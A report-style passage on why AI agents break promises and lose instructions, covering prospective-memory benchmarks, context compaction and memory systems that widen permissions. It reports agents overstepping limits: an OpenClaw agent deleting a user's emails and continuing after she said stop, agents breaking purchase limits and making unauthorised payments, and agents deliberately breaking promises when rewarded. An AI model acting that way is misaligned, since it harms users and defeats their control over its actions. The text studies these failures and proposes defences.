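If the supplier never gets its email about invoice 17, the agent may have broken its promise for any of several reasons.

| Cause | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing could send the email | The agent's tools and schedule when it made the promise | Add the missing tool, or have the agent decline |
| The agent never scheduled the email | No scheduling call in the trace | Check for the call before the reply goes out |
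| The agent lost track of the promise | The agent had the means but neither acted nor mentioned the promise again | Keep a ledger of open promises |
| Someone without standing cancelled it | A message from that person, followed by no email | State who may cancel |
| The agent chose to break it | A plan to deviate, or more broken promises when deviation pays | Remove the reward or the opportunity |

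Some remedies can make agents ignore more valid releases from their promises. Wei and colleagues found that telling GPT-6 Luna who could cancel a promise raised the share of valid releases it ignored from 21% to 49%. Showing Gemma an accurate record of whom it owed the promise to raised its share from 53% to 74%. The record left out releases, so it still listed the promise as open after it had ended. Adding releases to the record lowered the share to 32%.

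Better records are unlikely to stop an agent from breaking promises when its instructions reward it for doing so. Shi and colleagues suggest tracking promises and penalising inconsistency, but have not tested either. Penalties would not enable an agent without an email tool to keep a promise to send an email.

If an agent fails to send one email it promised, it is hard to tell whether it broke the promise deliberately, since its stated reasons may not reflect why it acted. It would be more informative to vary what the agent gains by breaking the promise while keeping the promise and the tools the same. If the agent breaks its promise only when it gains by doing so, forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

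Scheduling the email when the agent makes the promise protects against both forgetting and the session ending, because the agent no longer has to act when the promise falls due. The agent still has to remember to cancel the email if the supplier releases it from the promise.

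## Acting on an earlier instruction when its moment comes

Software can send a scheduled email even if the agent forgets it, but many instructions depend on the agent noticing something during other work. Suppose the finance manager tells the accounts agent on Monday morning, "If a supplier changes its bank details, check with me before you pay." Thirty invoices later, a supplier sends a new account number. The supplier's message contains no reminder of the manager's instruction, so the agent has to connect the two itself.

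### Remembering that there is something to do

In psychology, **prospective memory** means remembering to carry out an intended action at the right moment. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* describes two components, which it credits to the psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel. The prospective component is remembering that there is something to do, and the retrospective component is remembering what it is. An agent can have the retrospective component without the prospective one. If the manager asks what the agent should do about changed bank details, the question prompts the agent to look for the instruction, but the supplier's message does not.

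McDaniel and Einstein also set two conditions for a test of prospective memory, according to *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder*. There must be a delay between forming the intention and acting on it, and acting on it must require interrupting another activity. *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* describes a typical experiment, in which people decide whether strings of letters are real words. Without being reminded, they must also press a different key when they see the name of an animal, or at a set time.

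An agent's duties can fall due in at least four ways.

| Type of duty | Example | What the agent has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by an event | Check with the manager if a supplier changes its bank details | The change, in a message about something else |
| Triggered by a time | Send the manager a list of unpaid invoices at 4 p.m. | The time, which it may have to look up |
| Due at the end of the task | Finish the last message with the total paid | That the work is over |
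| Due at every stage | End each message with the number of invoices left | Each message it writes, and how far the work has got |

### Reminders nobody asked for

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests event- and time-triggered duties in conversations. Early in each conversation, the user mentions a fact or rule, called the constraint. After several turns on related topics, the user sends the trigger, a message that looks harmless but creates a problem when combined with the constraint. In one example, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later writes, "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello.

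The benchmark has 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. Each scenario has a clean version and an overloaded version, in which the trigger message also contains an unrelated request. Of the 488 scenarios, 289 also have a negative version, in which the problem has been resolved before the trigger, for example because the user has already restored a security setting, so the model should not mention it. The researchers checked that a frontier model could solve each task when given only the constraint and the trigger, and that the trigger alone didn't produce the reminder.

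The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct. The last four rows are for GPT-4.1 with a memory system instead of the full conversation.

| Set-up | Reminder due, clean | Reminder due, overloaded | Silence due | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 93% | 64% | 63% | 75% |
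| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% | 52% |
| Retrieval of similar turns | 69% | 28% | 63% | 52% |
| A-MEM | 51% | 23% | 56% | 41% |
| Mem0 | 71% | 34% | 56% | 53% |
| Letta-Sim | 75% | 54% | 55% | 62% |

More than three quarters of the tasks call for a reminder, so the overall score favours models that remind too often. GPT-5.2 gave a reminder in over half of the cases where the problem no longer existed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models may have learned to "always remind". Reasoning doesn't seem to cause GPT-5.2's unnecessary reminders, because its score on cases that needed no reminder was about the same with reasoning off.

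Three of the four memory systems did worse overall than GPT-4.1 with the full conversation. As in the procurement projects, searching for messages similar to the current one often missed the relevant one, because a trigger such as "I've arrived" doesn't resemble the earlier remark about a cello. In three of the benchmark's five categories, over 94% of triggers shared no content words with their constraint. Letta-Sim did better because it also keeps important facts permanently in the prompt, so the model has them available without a search.

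All four systems also gave more unnecessary reminders than GPT-4.1 alone. They may have retrieved the constraint without the later message that resolved it. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in memory systems, found failures of this kind, in which a search returned signs of progress on a project but missed evidence of which items were still unfinished.

These conversations averaged only 2,500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the full text fitted easily in context. But retrieval didn't help in longer conversations either. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 45% with the full text and 38% with retrieval. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 75%.

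### Recalling an instruction and acting on it

To find out whether models had lost the constraint or failed to act on it, the researchers added a direct question to the same conversations, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of cases when it saw only the constraint and the trigger, but in under 40% at 100,000 tokens. At that length, it could still retrieve the fact but usually didn't connect it to the trigger. Accuracy stayed near 90% in the category where triggers repeated words from the constraint.

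An explicit request for a reminder helps a great deal. In scenarios about the state of things, such as the cello, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder 57% of the time when the user only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user also asked for a warning. At 40,000 tokens, the request raised its score from 32% to 81%. Business instructions are usually explicit, so the main scores probably understate how well an agent would follow them. However, an accounts agent is nearly always busy with another task, and GPT-4.1 often missed reminders when the trigger message also asked for something else. Even with an explicit request, it gave only 60% of them, and 41% at 40,000 tokens.

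Models also give fewer reminders when they have to do hard reasoning between the constraint and the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solve a competition mathematics problem in that interval. It gave about 76% of the reminders after the problems that took the least reasoning and 40% after those that took the most. When the reasoning took 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47% of the reminders if it had solved the problem and 38% if it hadn't. The researchers suggest that this gap reflects how much capacity the model had left, though a failed attempt may also leave more confusing text in the context.

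### Instructions that compete with another task

A model can also neglect an instruction that is only a few lines away. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, ran more than 8,000 prompts in which a model's single reply had to follow a formatting instruction, such as to end with an exact phrase. Some prompts added a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or an article to summarise. Software checked whether the reply followed the instruction.

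Without a second task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B complied 86% to 89% of the time. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered compliance by 2.5 to 10.7 percentage points, and adding five lowered it by 17 to 19.5. Mittal reports an overall range of 2 to 21%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 points. Compliance fell much more for some instructions than for others, and the next table shows the change in percentage points after one arithmetic problem.

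| Instruction | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write the reply as JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban on commas at every word it writes, so the ban keeps affecting the reply, whereas an instruction about the ending applies only once, after hundreds of words about something else. By then, the text the model has just written may influence the next word more than the instruction does. Each type of instruction had only six examples, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

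Another explanation is possible. In the prompts, the arithmetic problem came after the original writing task, so a model might have put the required phrase at the end of its essay and then solved the problem, failing the check even though it had remembered the instruction. The comma results are some evidence against this, because a model that applied its instructions only to the essay would probably have used commas in the arithmetic.

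Mittal also tried putting the instruction under a heading marked "important" and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But these prompts left out the original writing task, which roughly halved the length of the replies in the test with one arithmetic problem, so the reminder may explain only part of the increase. In a smaller experiment that combined up to five instructions, a reminder raised the share of replies that followed all of them by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and sometimes lowered it.

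### Reporting progress at every stage

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, studied an instruction that applies throughout a task. They told customer-service agents in τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag naming the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software worked out the right tag from the state of the simulated environment.

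Four of the eleven models that did the full set of telephone-company tasks usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it and were right 91% to 99% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% after they finished. In between, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time, mostly because they named a stage that had already passed.

Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tagged the stage correctly 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task but 48% to 64% of the time after completion. Their wrong tags after completion always named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may come from how the models interpreted "completed". For example, an agent that has correctly passed a customer to a human may not treat the customer's problem as solved.

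The researchers also compared different reporting duties at fixed points in 12 scripted tasks. The table shows average compliance for nine models.

| Duty | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Add a marker to the final reply | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Write a status sentence at each stage | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| Add a machine-readable tag at each stage | 57.4% | 61.0% |

The models could produce the tag without difficulty. They added it correctly 98% of the time at the last stage, compared with 44% at earlier ones. Distance from the instruction can't explain the lower rate at earlier stages, because the last stage is the furthest from the instruction.

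Agents did well at duties due at the end of the scripted tasks, while the models in Mittal's study did badly at them. This may be because Mittal's models had to remember the final duty after solving a problem in the same reply, whereas the agents in the scripted tasks gave their final reply in a separate turn, with no tool call left to make. That would also explain the agents' failures at earlier stages, where they could carry on working instead of reporting.

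A reminder can reduce missing reports, but it doesn't stop a model from moving straight on to the next action. In another experiment with seven models, the largest gain from a reminder was 9.3 points, while six of the models scored 29 to 89 points lower at earlier stages than at the last one. At the two stages where an action was available or had just happened, the reminder cut missing reports from 25% to 17% of cases, but about half the time the models still made a tool call instead of reporting.

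The nine models also often failed to stop when the duty ended. After they had reported completion and the user had thanked them, they should have replied without a tag, but they added one in 63% to 100% of cases.

When software already tracks the state of a task, it can check the agent's report or write the report itself. Wang and colleagues advise against using the agent's tags alone to decide whether work continues. In one test, a harness that stopped whenever a tag was missing cut short 23% of runs.

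### A simulated week of delayed tasks

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) combines event- and time-triggered tasks in one long simulation based on Virtual Week, a psychological test. The simulation covers seven days in 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities and decides whether any of its 81 delayed tasks is due. It picks tasks from a menu that also contains decoys and whose labels reveal nothing about the tasks. Some tasks depend on the clock, an inbox or another source that the agent can see only if it checks. The user also cancels, reschedules or changes some tasks.

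The score combines due tasks that the agent chose (TP), choices that were not due (FP) and due tasks that it missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An agent that completes 50 of the 81 tasks on time, misses 31 and makes 10 wrong choices scores 100/141, or 71%. An agent that chose everything on the menu would catch every due task but would also make many wrong choices.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups, five of which appear below. A "nudge" is a periodic message that suggests checking for changes.

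| Set-up | Average score | Wrong choices, all models | Tasks from an earlier day completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60.0% | 199 | 45% |
| Agent keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 38% |
| Agent can switch nudges on | 65.1% | 178 | 50% |
| Automatic nudge every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 36% |
| Coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 273 | 11% |

The eight models averaged 65.1%, though the abstract gives that figure as the score of the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with optional nudges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help.

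More checking didn't reliably improve the results. The coordinator and its specialists scored much lower than agents working alone, though they looked up hidden information 1,661 times and the lone agents did so 106 times. With optional nudges, agents completed 55% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10% of those that required checking another source. An agent can work out from "at 4 p.m." that it needs a clock, but it gets no sign that a message it is waiting for has arrived. Single agents did best when the cue appeared in the scene. That matches the usual pattern in people, who tend to do worse on time-triggered tasks than on event-triggered ones.

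### Memory built for open commitments

In PM-Bench, the agent maintained its own to-do list as text. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) moved much of this work into ordinary code. Their system stores each delayed task as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). A language model extracts the tasks, interprets changes and determines whether an event has happened. The code compares times, filters out tasks that can't be due and marks completed ones as done.

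With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% on PM-Bench, compared with 67.7% without it and 47% to 58% with six general memory systems. It missed none of the seven tasks set on an earlier day, but missed four without the store. A small model, Gemma-E2B, improved from 4% to 66%. Changed tasks remained harder. DeepSeek-Chat missed 22% of them and Gemma-E2B missed 78%. All these results come from the same simulated week, so they may not carry over to other schedules.

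A second approach uses a separate model to decide when to interrupt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built a memory agent that watches another agent work and either inserts a reminder or stays silent. It raised success by 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, and by 6.8 points on τ²-bench.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the memory agent with their own system, Pro-Memory, which keeps a list of pending intentions and links each one to the messages that support it. On PM-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52% without memory, 66% with ordinary retrieval, 73% with the memory agent and 76% with Pro-Memory. But Pro-Memory also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which an agent in real use wouldn't normally get. When the researchers left out this learning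 in tests with GPT-4o, Pro-Memory led the memory agent by only about one point (70% compared with 69%).

Retrieval can also take open commitments into account directly. Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, keeps a ledger of commitments and raises the rank of past messages linked to one that has just fallen due. If cos is the similarity between a past message and the current one, the new score is

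score = cos × (1 + W·b)

where b is 1 if the message belongs to an open commitment that is now due, and 0 otherwise. With W = 0.3, a manager's instruction with a similarity of 0.40 gets a score of 0.52 and overtakes an unrelated message at 0.48. Because the formula multiplies, the boost does little for a message with almost no similarity.

Groff tested this on conversations modelled on TriggerBench. In 22 hard cases, ordinary retrieval never placed the relevant message in the top five, while the new formula did so 95.5% of the time. Only 17% to 29% of the naturally worded scenarios were hard, however, and the test measured only whether the search found the message, not whether a model then acted on it.

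### Letting go of fulfilled commitments

People sometimes carry out an intention again after they have fulfilled it. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the example of someone who passes a shop and buys bread a second time. A memory system that gives priority to commitments could make the same mistake more likely in an agent unless it also records when each commitment ends.

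Groff's system passed this test, boosting none of the 53 commitments that had already ended. Without their recorded status, it would have boosted all 53. But Groff built the ledger from the test's own answer key, so the system never had to detect when someone had fulfilled or withdrawn a commitment. Agents often get that step wrong, as when they recorded a colleague's invalid cancellation as a release.

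Pro-Memory has to judge this from the messages it receives. In one PM-Bench example, the user planned a call to an insurance desk and later cancelled it. Pro-Memory dropped the intention and stayed silent at the scheduled time, while an agent with A-Mem proposed the cancelled call again. Pro-Memory also removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it. When Bei and colleagues switched this feature off, false alarms rose with both Claude models.

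Removing an intention when the agent acts, rather than when a receipt arrives, can be too early. If the accounts agent emails the supplier about invoice 17 and the request times out, Pro-Memory could drop the promise even though the supplier has received nothing. No memory system can fulfil a promise if the agent has no tool for it, as was the case for many of the promises that Tang and colleagues studied.

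## What survives when an agent's memory is shortened or stored

A system such as Pro-Memory can remind an agent only of what the system has stored, and in a long task the harness eventually has to shorten everything else. Suppose the finance manager tells the accounts agent on Monday to ask before each large payment, and on Tuesday the bank confirms that it has paid invoice 17. On Friday the agent needs to remember both the instruction and the payment, and whether it does depends on how its memory works.

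### Five kinds of memory

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) distinguish four places where an agent's information can be: the context, the full history of the session, persistent memory that lasts between sessions, and the environment, such as files or the bank's records. They trace many failures to moments when the harness moves information between these places.

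With a **full transcript**, everything stays in the context until the window is full and compaction makes room. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. When the context reaches a set number of tokens, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a new context with the system prompt and the summary, and tells the agent to continue. Harnesses that clear old tool results keep the name and arguments of each call.

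A **retrieval store** adds to the model's context only the past messages that best match the new one. With **consolidated notes**, a model reads the history and writes short statements of facts, preferences and rules, which the harness loads into later sessions without the original conversation. A **structured ledger** has fixed fields, such as an invoice number, a status and a receipt, which software or a model updates after each event.

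| Memory | "Ask before each large payment" | "Invoice 17 is paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Stays word for word, but ever further back | Stays, with the bank's receipt |
| Compaction | Stays only if every summary restates it | Often stays as a statement without the receipt |
| Retrieval store | Appears only if the search finds it | Appears only if the search finds it |
| Consolidated notes | Stays, but may lose its conditions | Stays, but may not show whether the bank or the agent was the source |
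| Structured ledger | Stays if the ledger has a place for rules | Stays with its receipt, if software recorded the bank's reply |

In the procurement projects, retrieval worked poorly as a substitute for the transcript. A search can also return an instruction that the manager has since replaced. *Authority Before Utility* (2026) points to research on finding the record that still governs an action rather than the most similar one.

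### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but had told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

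Screenshots on programmer Simon Willison's blog show Yue telling the agent to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands to clear old mail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) adds that she had to intervene physically. A lost instruction can explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. That explanation is also Yue's own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her.

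In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had the same instruction not to act without permission. The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included it. When the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore made violations much more likely, though they still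 occurred in some sessions where the agent had it.

### How often summaries leave out a rule

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, a test suite for **side constraints**, which are users' instructions about how to carry out a task. Removing one leaves the goal unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories, producing 750 instances each for chat, tool use and online research. Another model judged whether the shortened context still contained the constraint.

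On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. A method that keeps only the last five turns kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Shorter histories helped, with up to about 90% of constraints remaining when the tool-use histories were 10,000 tokens long. Emphasis also helped a little. Calling the instruction "an important constraint" raised one summariser's retention in the tool-use setting from 24% to 38%.

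The inserted constraints had little to do with the conversations around them, so a summariser might reasonably have dropped them as irrelevant. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real software bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) examined what agents do after such a loss. Each of nine tasks gave an agent a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, and later a request that would break it. Chen ran seven models under seven conditions, three times per task, for 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule while the full history was in context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received it.

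The violation rate was 0% when the summary contained the rule and 38% when it did not. Summaries that omit a rule may also have other faults, so Chen tested the cause by editing the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none once Chen put the rule back. It also broke no rules with a long, unshortened history, so length was not the cause.

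The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. DeepSeek-V4 broke rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries but in 13% with summaries by GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. A company could reduce violations by changing only the model that writes the summaries. A larger word limit would also help, since 88% of summaries kept the rule at a limit of 300 words, compared with 23% at 15 words. Chen used tight limits in the main experiment, so the 30% figure may be too high for a harness with longer summaries.

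Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that break general safety rules without being told to. A company's purchase limit has to be in context for a model to follow it, and violations of the $100 limit rose by 43 points.

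### Why task scores can stay level

An agent that has lost a rule may still score well. Salle and colleagues tested this with OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on three benchmarks of long tasks. In one, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Under the rules in the opening message, the agent may not copy the existing program, use the internet, or submit anything other than an original implementation.

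| Number of compactions so far | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 2.41 |
| 30 | 2.65 |

The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last one, so a rule that one summary omits is unlikely to return. The chance of losing a rule varied. If it had been 31% for every rule at every compaction, nearly all the rules would have been gone by the tenth. One reason for the variation is that models differ greatly. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. The later figures also come from fewer runs, perhaps disproportionately from models that lose more rules, which could exaggerate the rise.

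Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, even though the lower threshold triggers compaction far more often. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers.

A coding agent's scores can stay level after a compaction because it saves its work in files. It can read the unfinished program, run it and work out what to do next. But those files don't include the ban on using the internet, and breaking the ban doesn't lower a score that counts passed tests. Similarly, an accounts agent that stops asking for approval loses no points if the test counts only how many of the 40 invoices it pays.

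Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, while rules about how to work are needed only to continue it correctly. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions, checked the next summary for each one, and found support for this explanation.

| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
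| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

ConPact gave a similar result, with instructions about process the least likely to survive. For example, "ask before each large payment" is more likely to disappear than "pay these 40 invoices" because it describes how to do the work rather than the result the manager wants.

The summaries in the real sessions kept 81% of instructions, far more than ConPact's 17%. But more than a third of those instructions described features to build, which summaries usually keep, and the models and harness were different. The ProgramBench results don't show that losing a rule leads to cheating, because cheating in those runs began before the first compaction. Chen's edited summaries are better evidence that a missing rule causes violations.

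### When a one-time approval becomes a standing one

A memory can also keep an instruction but change what it permits. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent during a file clean-up, "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent writes a note not to ask for confirmation. In a later session, it sends a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

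Let sc(H) be the situations that the instruction in the original conversation H covers, and sc(m) the situations that the note m covers. The note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation the user's instruction did not. Even with an accurate note, an agent can overgeneralise when it reads the note and decides what to do.

The researchers gave five Claude models 20 low-stakes coding chores and told them, in six ways, to stop asking for confirmation. A model judge rated 93% of the 599 resulting notes as broader than the instruction. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, in which the agent should have checked with the user before acting. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never acted without checking. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in about 80% of cases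 and Opus 4.7 in 49% to 58%.

On tasks with a single action, agents took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions when they worked from notes as when they worked from the original transcript. But on tasks where the agent applied a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

A reader could take one of the instructions, "you don't need to keep asking me", as a lasting preference about routine chores, but less easily as permission for large payments. The researchers also designed the later tasks to expose unsafe behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

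Notes can also leave out who said something. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term **authority collapse** for when a memory keeps a claim but drops the limits that its source placed on its use. For example, if a supplier writes that the finance manager has approved a payment, a note may record only that the manager approved it.

The experiment used 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of a pair. In one history the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action. The experiment covered seven ways of writing notes, most adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models. Authority collapse, in which the notes give an unauthorised claim too much authority, occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining one avoided it only by omitting every unauthorised claim. Across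 all combinations, the notes gave such claims too much authority in 17.8% of cases, kept the proper limits in 8.2% and left the claim out in the rest. When models later received notes without any sign of the source, they took the forbidden action about half the time.

An agent's memory can also misstate permissions that change over time. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, by Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), one model maintains a memory of a company's permissions and another acts on it without seeing the original history. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and an amendment then limits this to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "reception refreshments". The first model adds refreshments to the permission, and the second places an unauthorised $6,000 order.

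| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

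Structured records did worst when a model updated them in steps, so a fixed format doesn't make a ledger reliable. It does let software compare the entries with the true permissions. When the records wrongly allowed an action, the second model, which acted on them, took that action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the records, it took the action once in 390 trials. A more careful acting model would probably have made little difference, because the memory contained no sign of a problem.

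The agent's own activity can also corrupt its record of permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the second model's decisions back into the memory, the first model created 171 permission records based only on that log, compared with 4 when the log contained only neutral notices. This mainly harmed legitimate work. The share of authorised requests that the agent carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower by the third round, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

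### Keeping rules out of the summary

**Pinning** protects a rule by storing it outside the text that the harness summarises and reinserting it after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this eliminated violations in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases where simple pinning still fails. Putting the rule in the system prompt works similarly if the harness never summarises that prompt. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system prompt, but it raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 points for rules in a memory entry.

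The harness can pin only rules that have already been identified. A company can pin its written policies in advance, but the finance manager's instruction arrives in an ordinary message on Monday. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and add any constraints to a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. Asking the summariser itself to preserve constraints worked less well, and in the chat setting it kept less than 40% of them.

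To test whether the list changed behaviour, the researchers asked models to choose between two responses, one of which followed the constraint. A model can choose correctly by chance, so they calculated

effective retention = (c − c₀) / (c* − c₀)

where c is the share of correct choices after compaction, c₀ is the share without the constraint in a full history, and c* is the share with the constraint placed directly after the summary. A value of 1 means that compaction did no harm to compliance. With the extracted list, the value was between 0.96 and 1.01. The test did not measure how well the list handles rules that a user later withdraws, which would have to come off it.

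Users can also repeat a rule themselves. Repetition made summaries more likely to include the rule, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repeats. Restating the rule just after compaction is more direct, though users may not know when compaction has happened. Even with this restatement, deletions still occurred in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history can recover lost rules, but it used up to three times as many input tokens in experiments by Cerruti and colleagues. The improvement also may not last. In one purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

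### Labelling and revoking permissions

Besides pinning a rule to preserve its wording, a system can give each memory an authority label that records which actions the memory may justify. Zhan and colleagues used software to trace each note to the main message behind it and label the note by who wrote that message. The labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%, and the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

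*SAFE-Mem* (2026) shows how a label can allow one use of a memory and block another. For example, suppose a web page falsely states that a user's team has approved a password manager. The label lets the assistant store the statement as a description of the page, but not use it as the team's approval when the user asks which product to buy. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a model similarly assigns attributes to each memory, and fixed code decides how the agent may use it.

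But a note with a correct source label can still widen a permission, for example by turning a manager's approval of one payment into approval of all payments. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping only records whose sources all had the power to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorised ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Some false permissions remained because they cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed. A permission record therefore also needs the details that CapLease stores, such as the exact action and the number of uses.

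Few memory systems keep permissions up to date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, found only 72 that dealt with authority and almost no mechanisms for withdrawing permissions or letting them expire. In *ResidualAuth* (2026), Qwen3.6 scored 14 on questions about expired permissions when it relied on its running memory, 31 with the full history and 32 with an exact ledger, although the prompts also differed slightly.

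Even a system that is supposed to remove old entries may keep them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested Mem0, whose designers specify that it deletes contradicted memories. Mem0 kept them with an expiry marker when the researchers inserted the new policy directly, and didn't revoke them at all when the policy arrived through the normal note-writing process. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a system that deletes an entry must also separately check the summaries, rules and plans derived from it. If the manager withdraws an approval, for example, deleting the original message leaves in place any note that says "this supplier is approved".

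Another approach is to keep a permanent log of permission changes and have fixed code calculate the current permissions from it. Cerruti and colleagues had a model extract only the changes from each new part of the history. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but authorised ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%, because the model often missed new permissions and the code couldn't recover changes missing from the log.

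### When the rule stays but the count or receipt does not

An agent can keep every rule and still lack the information to apply it.

| What the agent still has | What it has lost | Possible mistake |
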